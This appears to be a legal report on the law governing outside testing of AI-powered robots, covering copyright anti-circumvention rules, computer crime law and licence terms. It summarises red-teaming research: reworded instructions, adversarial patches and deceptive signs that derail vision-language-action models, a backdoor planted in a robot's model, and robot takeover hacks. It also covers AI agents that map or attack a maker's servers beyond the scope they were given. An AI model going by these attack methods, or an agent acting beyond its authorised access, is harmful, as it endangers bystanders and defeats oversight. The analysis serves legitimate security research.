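The July ruling strengthens the Register's conclusion on guardrails. If a tester persuades a robot to swing a knife after it has refused, the result is an arm movement, which is not a copyrighted work. This is a simpler reason to keep such tests outside section 1201 than the Register's argument about how many prompts get through. This reasoning doesn't cover NTIA's example, because a system prompt may well be a copyrighted work.

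A New York judge, Paul Engelmayer, took a different view of SearchGuard in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on July 31 that he had let the main claims go ahead. He held that SearchGuard can be an access control even though human visitors pass freely. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he compared it to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for other visitors. He distinguished the California case because Reddit had described specific terms in its Google agreement requiring protection against unauthorised access.

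Perlmutter argued that guardrails can't be access controls because so many prompts pass. Engelmayer's reasoning weakens that argument, because SearchGuard also lets nearly everyone through. Both judges also accepted that disguising automated requests as human ones could be circumvention, which is hard to reconcile with Perlmutter's relaxed view of switching internet addresses. A laboratory that sends a million disguised requests to a robot maker's servers should therefore not rely too heavily on the 2024 recommendation. Both judges ruled before trial and assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so neither ruling settles what SerpApi did.

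A measure that only asks people to stay out is different from one that blocks them. In a 2025 case against OpenAI, a judge held that robots.txt, a file telling automated programs which pages to leave alone, is only a request. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), on Barry Sookman's blog, quotes the judge's finding that a program can reach the pages by "impertinently disregarding" the file. A system prompt that tells a robot to be careful resembles such a request, while a separate program that blocks dangerous commands is more like SearchGuard. But someone suing over the bypassing of that program would still have to show what copyrighted work it protects.

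The judges agreed that people other than copyright owners may sue if a violation injures them. A robot maker that licenses its on-board model from another company might therefore have its own claim. Engelmayer left open whether circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement, a question on which the appeals courts disagree. If a connection is required, a tester whose copying is fair use has a strong defence even without an exemption. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), so a laboratory in Silicon Valley cannot count on this defence.

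### An encrypted model inside a robot

No court or Register of Copyrights has ruled on whether someone may unlock a robot's on-board model to study its behaviour. But the Register's 2024 reasoning depends on facts about online services, and most of those facts are different when the model runs on a robot in the laboratory.

In 2024 the main obstacle was the provider's control of its servers. A robot maker can cut off updates and remote services, but it can't easily take back a model stored in a robot that the laboratory owns. For a robot, the obstacle is the encryption on the model. The statute defines circumvention to include decrypting an encrypted work, so Perlmutter's finding that researchers were not circumventing anything doesn't carry over. Her reservations about letting people use other companies' servers, and about the cost to those companies, don't apply either.

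Her fair use analysis applies less directly here, because it was about people who sent prompts to a service. The supporters said they would reproduce only small portions of an AI system, but a laboratory that decrypts a model normally copies all of it. The Register accepted copying control software in full in 2015, and the argument for studying a model is similar.

"Jailbreaking" also has an older meaning that matters more for robots. In earlier rulemakings it meant gaining access to a device's operating system to install or remove software, which Perlmutter distinguished from jailbreak prompts. A tester who asks a robot to pretend it is a villain in a play is using a jailbreak prompt. A tester who defeats the start-up check so that the robot will run a modified model is doing something much closer to the older kind of jailbreaking, and Perlmutter's favourable ruling on prompts won't help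 her. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Retraining a model to ignore its guardrails may not be circumvention, but the laboratory still has to decrypt the model first.

Whether the research exemption protects the decryption depends on the laboratory's purpose. Looking for a way to hijack the robot qualifies if the other conditions are met. Looking for ordinary requests that cause injuries probably qualifies, though a maker could contest it. A study of whether the robot serves some people more slowly would be hard to fit within the exemption, and the Librarian has adopted no other exemption for it. A laboratory that decrypts the model for a real security study and happens to notice the slower service should be safer, because the word "solely" refers to its purpose at the time of decryption.

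The refusal left a gap for embodied products, and nobody in 2024 had shown the Register that gap. A laboratory could offer the kind of evidence she found missing by naming a robot, describing its encrypted model and documenting a bias study it had dropped on legal advice.

### Whether model weights are copyrighted programs

The exemption covers only computer programs, and nobody in 2024 tried to prove that a model's weights are programs. Geiger told the hearing that the supporters wanted access to the user interface, "the code that drives the algorithm" and the interfaces that other software uses to connect to a system. Perlmutter wrote that the copyright status of generative AI models "has not been conclusively determined", and she didn't decide the question because she didn't need to.

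The Copyright Act defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to bring about a certain result. A robot's weights arguably fit this definition, because the robot uses them to turn camera images into movements and "indirectly" is a broad term. But a weight is a number rather than an instruction, and a separate program reads the weights and does the arithmetic. An engineer would probably call the weights data.

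Copyright also might not protect weights at all. The D.C. Circuit held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and a training program sets the weights without an engineer choosing individual values. A maker would reply that its staff chose the training data, the model's design and the goals of training, much as a photographer chooses a scene and lets the camera record it. But copyright covers expression and not methods of operation, and it is hard to say what a file of weights expresses. Both sides argue by analogy, and a court could accept either argument.

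The consequences for a tester are rather odd.

| If the weights are | Does section 1201 cover a lock on them? | Does the research exemption help? |
|---|---|---|
| A copyrighted program | Yes | Yes, for security research |
| Copyrighted, but not a program | Yes | No |
| Not copyrighted | Not if the lock protects only the weights | The tester doesn't need it for the weights |

The middle row is the worst for testers, because the ban would apply and the exemption would not, even for research on how to stop strangers from hijacking the robot. The last row would free testers from section 1201 only if the maker had locked the weights separately. Many makers might encrypt the weights together with the firmware, which is a copyrighted program. Search Engine Journal reported that the July ruling against Google did not require an access control to be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material. On that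 reasoning, a single lock on both would count as an access control because it protects the firmware. A security tester could then rely on the exemption for the firmware, but a bias tester could not.

A maker might also argue that its model has memorised copyrighted text or pictures from its training data, so a lock on the weights protects those works. Google's difficulty over the licensed images suggests the maker would have to show that the lock operates with the authority of whoever owns those works, and it may not know who that is.

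Until a court decides, a laboratory can reduce the risk by leaving the weights encrypted, where the robot's design allows it, and unlocking only the program that runs the model. It can then feed that program recorded or simulated camera images and note the resulting movements. The program is clearly software, so studying its security this way fits the exemption's wording much better than extracting the whole model does. However, the laboratory can then run the model only on the robot's own computer, so testing it in ten thousand simulated kitchens would be slow.

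## What testers have done to robots and vehicles, and what access they needed

Outsiders have tested robots by using them as any customer might, opening them up, connecting to them over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and going through the makers' servers. Some of the best-known tests combined several of these kinds of access. Which laws apply depends largely on the kind of access. AI researchers have mostly studied how robots respond to words, pictures and objects, while security researchers have looked for ways to take control of them. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots run by large AI models, covers both because a robot's networks and cloud services carry their own risks.

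### Words, objects and signs

Many recent tests involve vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction directly into movements. A tester can learn a good deal about such a model just by giving it instructions.

In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot that carries out an instruction would still do so if the user phrased it differently. They showed GPT-4o a picture of the robot's surroundings and asked it for new ways to describe the same task. In a simulator, they then told OpenVLA, a robot model that anyone can download, to pick up a Coke can from 25 starting positions. It succeeded 76% of the time with the simulator's standard instruction and about 31% of the time with 100 new instructions, four for each starting position.

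The failures followed no clear pattern. OpenVLA carried out "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but not "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can". The success rate of a smaller model, 3D-Diffuser, fell from 90% to 53% on one set of tasks and from 79% to 3% on another.

Failing to pick up a can is not dangerous, so Karnik and colleagues also looked for unsafe behaviour, which they defined as making objects fall off the table. The 3D-Diffuser model did this even after harmless instructions, such as a request to turn a blue object ten degrees and keep it in place. They gave examples but did not report how often this happened. They ran all their tests in simulation, on models that are now at least two years old.

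In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the scene but not the robot's instructions. They added one object that could lead to an accident and adjusted its position over at most ten rounds. They tested six models in a simulator, with ten trials per scenario. The accident they were looking for happened in 65% to 95.5% of trials, depending on the model. Most of the unsafe behaviour occurred while the robot was doing its job, not after it had stopped working properly.

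π0.5, one of the more capable models, had the highest accident rate, and OpenVLA had the lowest. The researchers thought OpenVLA's rate was probably lower partly because it was worse at ordinary tasks, since some accidents can happen only once a robot is several steps into a task. A robot may therefore have a low accident rate only because it is less capable.

They then tested π0 and π0.5 on a real Franka arm, which is common in research laboratories. They ran ten trials per task, and the arm behaved unsafely more than 80% of the time. Their categories of unsafe behavior cover damage to property, the robot and the surroundings, and misuse of dangerous items. They did not directly measure how often a robot would injure a person.

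To find these accidents, the researchers had to run each model repeatedly and record the arm's path, but they did not need to read the models' weights. Reducing the danger required more access, because their safety guard monitors a model's internal signals and intervenes when it detects unsafe behaviour. The guard cut the accident rate by up to 59.5%. An outsider who can only use a robot could probably show that it is unsafe, but could not build this kind of guard for it.

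Other researchers have designed objects to cause model errors. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a textured ball three centimetres across made robots fail to grasp things, both in simulation and on real hardware. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used printed patches and measured how much access to the model's weights helps an attacker. The figures below are for OpenVLA in simulation.

| What the camera saw | Share of attempts that failed |
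|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% |
| An ordinary patch | 39.5% |
| A patch designed without the weights, by an earlier method | 42.3% |
| A patch designed without the weights, by the new method | 86.0% |
| A patch designed with the weights | 100% |

With the earlier method, a tester without the weights did hardly better than someone using an ordinary patch. The new method closes most of the gap between testers with and without the weights. In a more realistic setting that the researchers call physical, it reached 79.3% without the weights, compared with 100% with them. Access to the weights is becoming less important for this kind of test, although these numbers come from one model and one set of tasks.

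The researchers also printed a patch and showed it to a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm moved to the position they had chosen and stayed there until they removed the patch, then resumed its task. It stopped again when they showed it the patch a second time. The chosen position was harmless, but a stranger who stopped a kitchen robot this way could still disrupt its work.

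*CHAI* (2025) applied a similar idea to drones and driverless vehicles, using signs with words on them. In one scenario, a drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The researchers put a sign on the crowded roof, worded to make the drone's model pick it. In others, a car waits for pedestrians to cross, and a police drone searches for a missing patrol car. The signs misdirected the vehicles, and the researchers repeated the driving test with printed signs and real robotic vehicles.

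The driving tests used versions of DriveLM, a research system, so it is unclear how a commercial driverless taxi would respond. An outsider could test a taxi by holding up a sign in front of it, without access to its software, but the taxi would be on a public street with passengers inside.

### Opening the robot

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) is probably the most detailed public examination of a humanoid robot's software. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the robot security company Alias Robotics, studied the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. He removed the chest cover to reach the main circuit board, copied all the robot's files and watched its network traffic.

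Unitree had encrypted its configuration files with two layers of its own design. Mayoral-Vilches worked out enough of the design to decrypt files away from the robot, which was possible because Unitree had used fixed keys. He published his decryption tools in the report's appendices.

He found that the G1 robot was sending data on sound, images, its surroundings and its motors to outside servers without telling the user. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that it did so every 300 seconds. They also called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

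Mayoral-Vilches then installed an AI agent on the G1 that mapped Unitree's cloud servers and prepared an attack on them. The testing, which had begun with taking a screwdriver to the robot, had now reached the edge of Unitree's own network. He argued from this experiment that robots need AI-powered defences. He works for a robot security company, which benefits if people take the danger seriously, but other researchers can check the technical findings on another G1.

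Testing an on-board model may also involve changing it. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes computer scientists who planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret code word, in a robot's AI model. Planting a backdoor requires the ability to alter the model, but anyone who knows the code word can then trigger it through ordinary use. A buyer who tests the robot only by talking to it is unlikely to guess the word.

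None of these researchers reported decrypting a vision-language-action model in a robot already on sale. AI researchers can avoid the need for decryption by testing unlocked models such as OpenVLA. Security researchers do open commercial robots, but they mainly look for ways to control the robot's computer or get at its data. As a result, there is little public evidence about how the locked models in commercial robots behave when outsiders test them thoroughly.

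### Bluetooth and Wi-Fi

Several robot testers have taken control of a machine without touching it, as researchers did when they hacked a Jeep over the internet in 2015. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gave an attacker complete control of four models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over.

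Unitree replied nine days later that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). Unitree also acknowledged "network-related issues", which might refer to the data transmissions, but the news report connected the statement with the Bluetooth flaw.

Researchers kept finding new flaws in the company's robots. Laflamme and another researcher split the cost of a Go2 and tested it for seven days in the other researcher's home (*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme, 2026). They found two ways to gain full control of the robot, each in a different version of the firmware. One worked over the network without a login, and the other used data stored in the phone app.

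Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Laflamme gained full control from within Bluetooth range without pairing or plugging in a cable. This test also depended on Unitree's cloud service, which would help any logged-in customer recover a robot's secret key without checking whether that customer owned the robot.

Laflamme warned that an attacker could spy through the robot, alter its on-board AI models or switch off collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds. He showed that one G1 could take over another, but tested this on only two robots in the same room. Nobody knows how quickly such an attack would spread through a warehouse.

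Unitree repaired the ownership check within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid him at least $5,000 in rewards. He called the cooperation close to ideal. Flaws in the robot's own firmware took longer to fix. When The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared in August, nobody had verified which firmware versions were safe. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released new firmware on September 1 that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

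Three Spanish researchers examined the controller app of the Vision 60, a robot dog that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a password, watch through its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, said in an advisory that no fix had been reported.

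Modern Robotics & A.I. also described a database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, launched it on December 2, 2026. Of the 1,134 flaws assessed, attackers could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. The database contained confirmed evidence of a fix for about half of the 255 flaws specific to robots, compared with 90% of those in AI software.

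These numbers measure the access an attacker needs once somebody has found the flaw. Finding it may take much more access, so the numbers don't show that outside testers seldom need to open a robot. In the best example, a flaw in Shark robot vacuums, the researcher had to take one apart to discover an attack that worked from anywhere.

### Other people's robots

A researcher who uses the name tokay0 extracted a digital certificate from a Shark vacuum through a connection meant for engineers. The vacuum used the certificate to identify itself to SharkNinja's cloud service, which ran on Amazon's servers. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), SharkNinja had set the permissions so broadly that the certificate also worked for other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region.

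He bought a second vacuum, a different model, and used the first one's certificate to control the second and watch its camera feed. The same access could have revealed a household's floor plan and Wi-Fi password. Testing on his own vacuum let him show, without intruding on anyone else's home, that he could access a stranger's.

To find out how many households were at risk, he needed information about other people's vacuums. He watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of those vacuums responded in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands. It isn't entirely clear how he got those responses. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* described them as replies to "a command probe", but Modern Robotics & A.I. wrote that the vacuums "were simply seen on the network". Both said he had not broken into the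 vacuums.

Tokay0 said that he first contacted SharkNinja on March 1, 2026, and that it acknowledged his report eleven days later. In July the company promised to finish the fix by July 10 but missed the date. He published his method the following week and recorded the flaw as fixed on July 20. Tom's Hardware quoted SharkNinja as saying it had "completely addressed" the problem. The fix needed only a server-side change, so it is hard to see why it took more than four months.

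Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, gained access to strangers' robots more or less by accident. He wanted to steer his DJI Romo, a vacuum costing about $2,000, with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, then extracted the security token that identified him as the vacuum's owner. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

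Azdoufal could watch live video from strangers' homes, listen through the microphones and see floor plans. He told the technology site The Verge, which asked him to find a Romo that one of its journalists had reviewed. PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026) reports that he used only the serial number to produce an accurate floor plan of the journalist's apartment and a live video feed. DJI had already told The Verge that it had fixed the flaw. Azdoufal maintained that he had not hacked anything or bypassed any security.

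DJI gave a different account in *Security and Continuous Improvement*, writing that it had found the problem itself in late January, before two independent researchers reported it. The company said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data and attributed most of the unusual activity to researchers' testing. DJI told Popular Science, in *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, that it had released updates on February 8 and 10. PetaPixel reported on February 24 that other flaws remained and that DJI expected to fix them within weeks. Tom's Hardware reported that the researcher later received a $30,000 reward.

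DJI also said that independent organisations had already certified the Romo against several security standards, but this evidently did not guarantee that the company's servers distinguished between customers.

In an older case, two researchers found that Unitree had installed an apparent backdoor in its Go1 robot dog that let anyone watch customers around the world, Axios reported in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). In all three cases, the main danger was to people who had no part in the test and probably did not know about it.

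### What simulation can replace

Simulation is well suited to testing large numbers of instructions and arrangements of objects. A real arm takes time over each attempt, which Karnik and colleagues noted makes repeated testing expensive, and someone has to pick up anything it drops. The Franka experiments suggest that some accidents found in simulation also happen in reality.

The match isn't always so good. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests of OpenVLA on a UR5e, a common industrial arm, with live cameras and no extra training for the new setting. The researchers tried to recreate a scene from the model's training, then built one it had not seen. The arm moved steadily in both but followed nearly the same path even when they moved the objects.

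A robot like that would give misleading results in a safety test. It might ignore an object that caused accidents in simulation, but it might also fail to avoid a hand in its way. The comparison puts OpenVLA at somewhat of a disadvantage, since a company would normally train a model on its own robot before selling it. Still, a laboratory can't assume that a particular machine will behave as its simulated kitchen predicts, so it should repeat the most serious failures on the real product.

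A laboratory that can't get a readable copy of a commercial robot's model has to test a substitute, such as OpenVLA, in simulation, and the results may not apply to the commercial robot.

Testers need the actual machine to measure how hard a robot's hand squeezes or how quickly the robot stops when someone presses the emergency button. A simulator can estimate these figures, but the estimates depend on what its builders assumed about the motors and sensors. The laboratory can use a dummy in place of a person, which would be sensible in any test where collision detection might fail.

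Security flaws are even harder to find in simulation, because many come from mistakes in the maker's software. A simulator built from the G1's published specifications would presumably not have included Unitree's fixed encryption keys. Mayoral-Vilches made this argument for hands-on research, citing earlier work in which examining industrial robots revealed backdoors that no abstract model would have predicted. Simulating the maker's servers is harder still, because an outsider doesn't know how their permissions are set. She can test those permissions with two robots of her own, as tokay0 did, but she is still using the maker's service.

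The table below compares the main tests. "Lock" has its everyday meaning (encryption, a password or a similar barrier). The last column covers loss of privacy as well as injury.

| Act | Did the tester get past a lock? | Whose property was involved | Who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording instructions for OpenVLA in a simulator | No | Testers' computers and a public model | Nobody |
| Placing a risky object near a real Franka arm | No | Laboratory equipment | Anyone within the arm's reach |
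| Showing printed signs to robotic vehicles | No | Test vehicles | People near the vehicles |
| Opening a G1 and decrypting its files | Yes, encryption | The robot and Unitree's software | People near the robot while it is running |
| Taking over a G1 by Bluetooth | Yes, with a key recovered through Unitree's cloud | Two robots and Unitree's servers | People near either robot |
| Using one Shark vacuum's certificate to control another | He used an extracted certificate that the servers accepted | Two vacuums he had bought and SharkNinja's cloud service | Other owners, if he had gone further |
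| Using one Romo owner's token to reach other Romos | Azdoufal says no; the servers accepted his token | His own vacuum, DJI's servers and nearly 7,000 other vacuums | Households within view of the cameras |

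## Other laws that can reach a tester

Sammy Azdoufal said he had not bypassed any security when he saw inside strangers' homes through DJI's servers. If that is true, section 1201 had little bearing on what he did, but computer crime law was still relevant. The research exemption to section 1201 leaves that law in force, along with contract and trade secret law, the rules for particular kinds of machines, and the ordinary duty not to injure people.

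### Computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access. The Act covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, including robots and their makers' servers. People who suffer damage or loss from a violation may also sue.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the test is whether the "gates" to that part of the computer are up or down for a particular person, whatever their purpose. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as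 gates or whether contractual limits do too.

Lower courts have mostly ruled for researchers who only break a website's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake accounts to test hiring websites for discrimination, and a federal judge held that breaching the sites' terms of service would not violate the CFAA. Continuing after a direct warning is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

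A laboratory that has bought a robot can presumably authorise its own access to the robot's computer systems under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes a case that supports this. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner sued Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage, and the court allowed the CFAA claim to go ahead. The decision suggests that a carmaker can need permission to access the computer systems in a customer's car, and the customer is the obvious person to give it.

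Sony took the opposite position in 2011, when it sued George Hotz under both the CFAA and section 1201 for breaking the locks on his own PlayStation 3. The parties settled within months, so the court never decided whether it can be unlawful for owners to access their own consoles. Sony's argument would be stronger against a laboratory that rents a robot for $499 a month, especially if the contract bars all customers from accessing the folder that holds the on-board model.

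A tester who uses the maker's servers needs someone else's permission. The researcher tokay0 owned both of the Shark vacuums in his experiment, but he reached the second through SharkNinja's cloud service with a certificate that belonged to the first. Owning both vacuums doesn't settle whether he had permission to use the service that way. Azdoufal's case is even harder because, although his first view of a stranger's home may have been an accident, he knew after that that the vacuums weren't his. The journalist who asked him to look at a particular Romo could perhaps consent to the video, but not to the use of DJI's servers.

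Testers of physical products can also face greater liability under the CFAA because these products can injure people. Someone suing under that law normally has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, but that threshold doesn't apply if the violation caused physical injury or threatened public health or safety. The maximum prison sentence for intentionally damaging a computer without authorization by sending it code also rises to 20 years if the person recklessly causes serious bodily injury.

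State computer crime laws can cover more conduct than the federal one. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that California's statute covers someone who logs in with a valid password and then takes or uses data without permission. On that reading, *Van Buren* gives no protection in California state court. The statute also lets the computer's owner or lessee sue. A laboratory that used its own robot's login to download the maker's internal files could have a federal defence and still lose under state law.

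### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against good-faith security researchers. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as putting in writing a position the department had long held informally.

The policy is in section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's handbook for its lawyers. It takes its definition of good-faith security research from the Register's 2021 recommendation on the research exemption, so it sets much the same conditions on the tester's purpose, the avoidance of harm and the use of the findings. Unlike the exemption, it mentions online services and does not separately require that the tester lawfully acquired the machine or had the operator's permission. It could therefore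 help someone who tested a server without permission.

Other parts of the policy also protect people who are not researchers. Prosecutors will not bring a case for "exceeding" access unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the defendant entered one that was closed to her. She must also have known the facts that made her access unauthorized. Breaking the terms of a public website is not enough. The department could still bring cases over contracts that bar someone from particular files in all circumstances, so the rented robot's model folder remains a concern.

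The policy also gives an example much like the Romo. Prosecutors may charge a person who is authorized to use only her own account on a web service "but instead accesses someone else's account". Weak security doesn't excuse her, since prosecutors can use even a barrier that failed as evidence that she knew she lacked permission. They must also consider whether the activity risked bodily harm, which a robot test might do, though a webcam test seldom does.

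Makers have some control over how the policy applies. If a company sends a clear cease-and-desist letter and the tester understands it, the department treats her as unauthorized from then on. Jones reported in *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review* that the EFF objected to this and also complained that the word "solely" leaves out much of how research really happens. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) was unsure how the definition applied to researchers who are paid, such as through rewards for reporting flaws. The research factor still applies after a letter, so a prosecutor should decline a case against a good-faith researcher even if her access was unauthorized.

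The policy binds federal prosecutors but not state prosecutors. Federal prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA, and if they want to go against its written recommendation, they must tell the Deputy Attorney General's office. The policy also doesn't affect civil liability under the CFAA, as Mondaq noted, because a company that sues is exercising its own right under the statute. A defendant can't enforce the policy either, since the manual expressly creates no rights against the United States.

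The policy appears to be still in force. The Department of Justice has archived its 2022 press release, but the manual's page still carries the policy, marked "updated May 2022". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted it as current in October. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), telling the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order neither repeals the policy nor mentions good-faith research, but it may make prosecutors look harder at testers who use AI tools.

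The policy leaves the same gap over AI behaviour as copyright law does. In April 2024, HackerOne asked the department to clarify that the policy protects AI red-teaming for harms unrelated to security (HackerOne 2024). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quoted the company's chief legal officer, who said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department had issued no further guidance by early 2026. The gap matters mainly for tests on servers, because a laboratory that studies bias in a robot it owns has probably not accessed anything without authorization.

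### Testers who use AI agents

Mayoral-Vilches installed an AI agent on a Unitree humanoid, and the agent mapped the maker's cloud servers and prepared an attack. A similar agent run by a laboratory could break into the servers even if the laboratory had told it to stay on the robot.

Under present law the laboratory would have a decent defence, because the main CFAA offences require intentional access. Leonard Bailey, who once ran the computer crime section's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current CFAA to address break-ins by AI companies' own agents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, thought that claiming a lack of intent becomes less convincing with each break-in, since companies now know what their agents can do. The defence would also be weaker for a laboratory whose agent had escaped before.

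Cohen and colleagues think a company that switched off an agent's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks could be charged with intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage, though no court has applied that offence to a modern AI model. They advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved them before the test begins, which also suits a laboratory.

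Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close the gap with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking. Reports from the start of October disagree about whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described plans to introduce it.

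The US senators' bill on AI agent liability, as described, would reach testers. According to the fullest summary, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), an operator would face criminal and civil liability if she knew that her agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if she knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the test for users more simply as reckless deployment.

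A laboratory that uses someone else's agent to test a robot would be an operator, and one that builds or retrains its own might also count as a developer. Being a developer is riskier, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and an agent built to find security flaws can obviously hack. Testing a robot the laboratory owns should still be lawful as long as the agent stays on the robot, because there would be no unauthorized access. The risk is that the agent follows the robot's connection to the maker.

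None of these accounts mentions an exception for good-faith research. According to 葉, the bill would also let state attorneys general bring cases, and the Justice Department's policy doesn't bind them. If Congress takes up the bill, a clause protecting careful testers would be worth asking for.

### Licence terms

Makers commonly forbid reverse engineering in the terms customers accept when they set up a product or its app. Courts have often enforced such clauses. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on reverse engineering in a licence packaged with software, even though copyright law might have allowed the reverse engineering as fair use. The Eighth Circuit reached a similar result for a click-through licence in *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005).

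The maker must show that the tester agreed to the terms. Clicking "I accept" in the robot's app is usually enough, but a notice buried on a website often isn't. Agreement is harder to show for a second-hand robot that the previous owner set up, because the new buyer may never have seen the contract. However, she will probably need her own account to get updates, and will have to accept the terms to open one.

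A court may also find that copyright law overrides a contract claim. The Second Circuit did so in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a case about copied song lyrics, so the outcome could depend on where the maker sues. Even if the contract claim survives, damages normally compensate for actual loss, and a maker seems to lose little when someone measures a robot's grip in private. Losing the account is a more practical threat, because a robot that needs its maker's servers or human operators may then stop working properly in the middle of a study.

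Clauses that forbid publishing results are weaker. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments of a product. A laboratory that reports how often its robot drops a knife has a good argument that this law protects it. But the Act doesn't void a ban on reverse engineering, and it still lets makers protect trade secrets.

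### Trade secrets

Trade secret law restricts testers less than most of them probably expect. A maker has to show that someone acquired, used or disclosed a secret improperly, for instance by theft, bribery or breaking a duty of confidence. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. The Supreme Court took the same view in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), when it called taking a known product apart a fair way to discover how it works.

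For an embodied AI product, the most valuable trade secret is often the on-board model, and every machine sold contains an encrypted copy. A laboratory that buys the robot and decrypts the model seems to be doing the kind of reverse engineering the statute allows. The maker would answer that the licence forbade it, which makes the decryption a breach of contract. But a promise not to reverse engineer isn't obviously a promise to keep a secret, and courts haven't settled whether breaking that promise counts as acquiring the secret by improper means.

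A tester who gets some of the information from the maker's servers has a harder time defending the work as reverse engineering. Laflamme's takeover of the G1 relied on a key that any logged-in customer could recover with help from Unitree's cloud service. A company could call that electronic spying. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that automatically collecting huge numbers of insurance quotes might be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A tester who works only from the robot itself avoids this argument.

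The 2016 Act also protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A laboratory that finds an illegal defect can therefore show the safety regulator how the defect works, even if publishing the same details would be risky.

### Vehicles, drones, radios and medical devices

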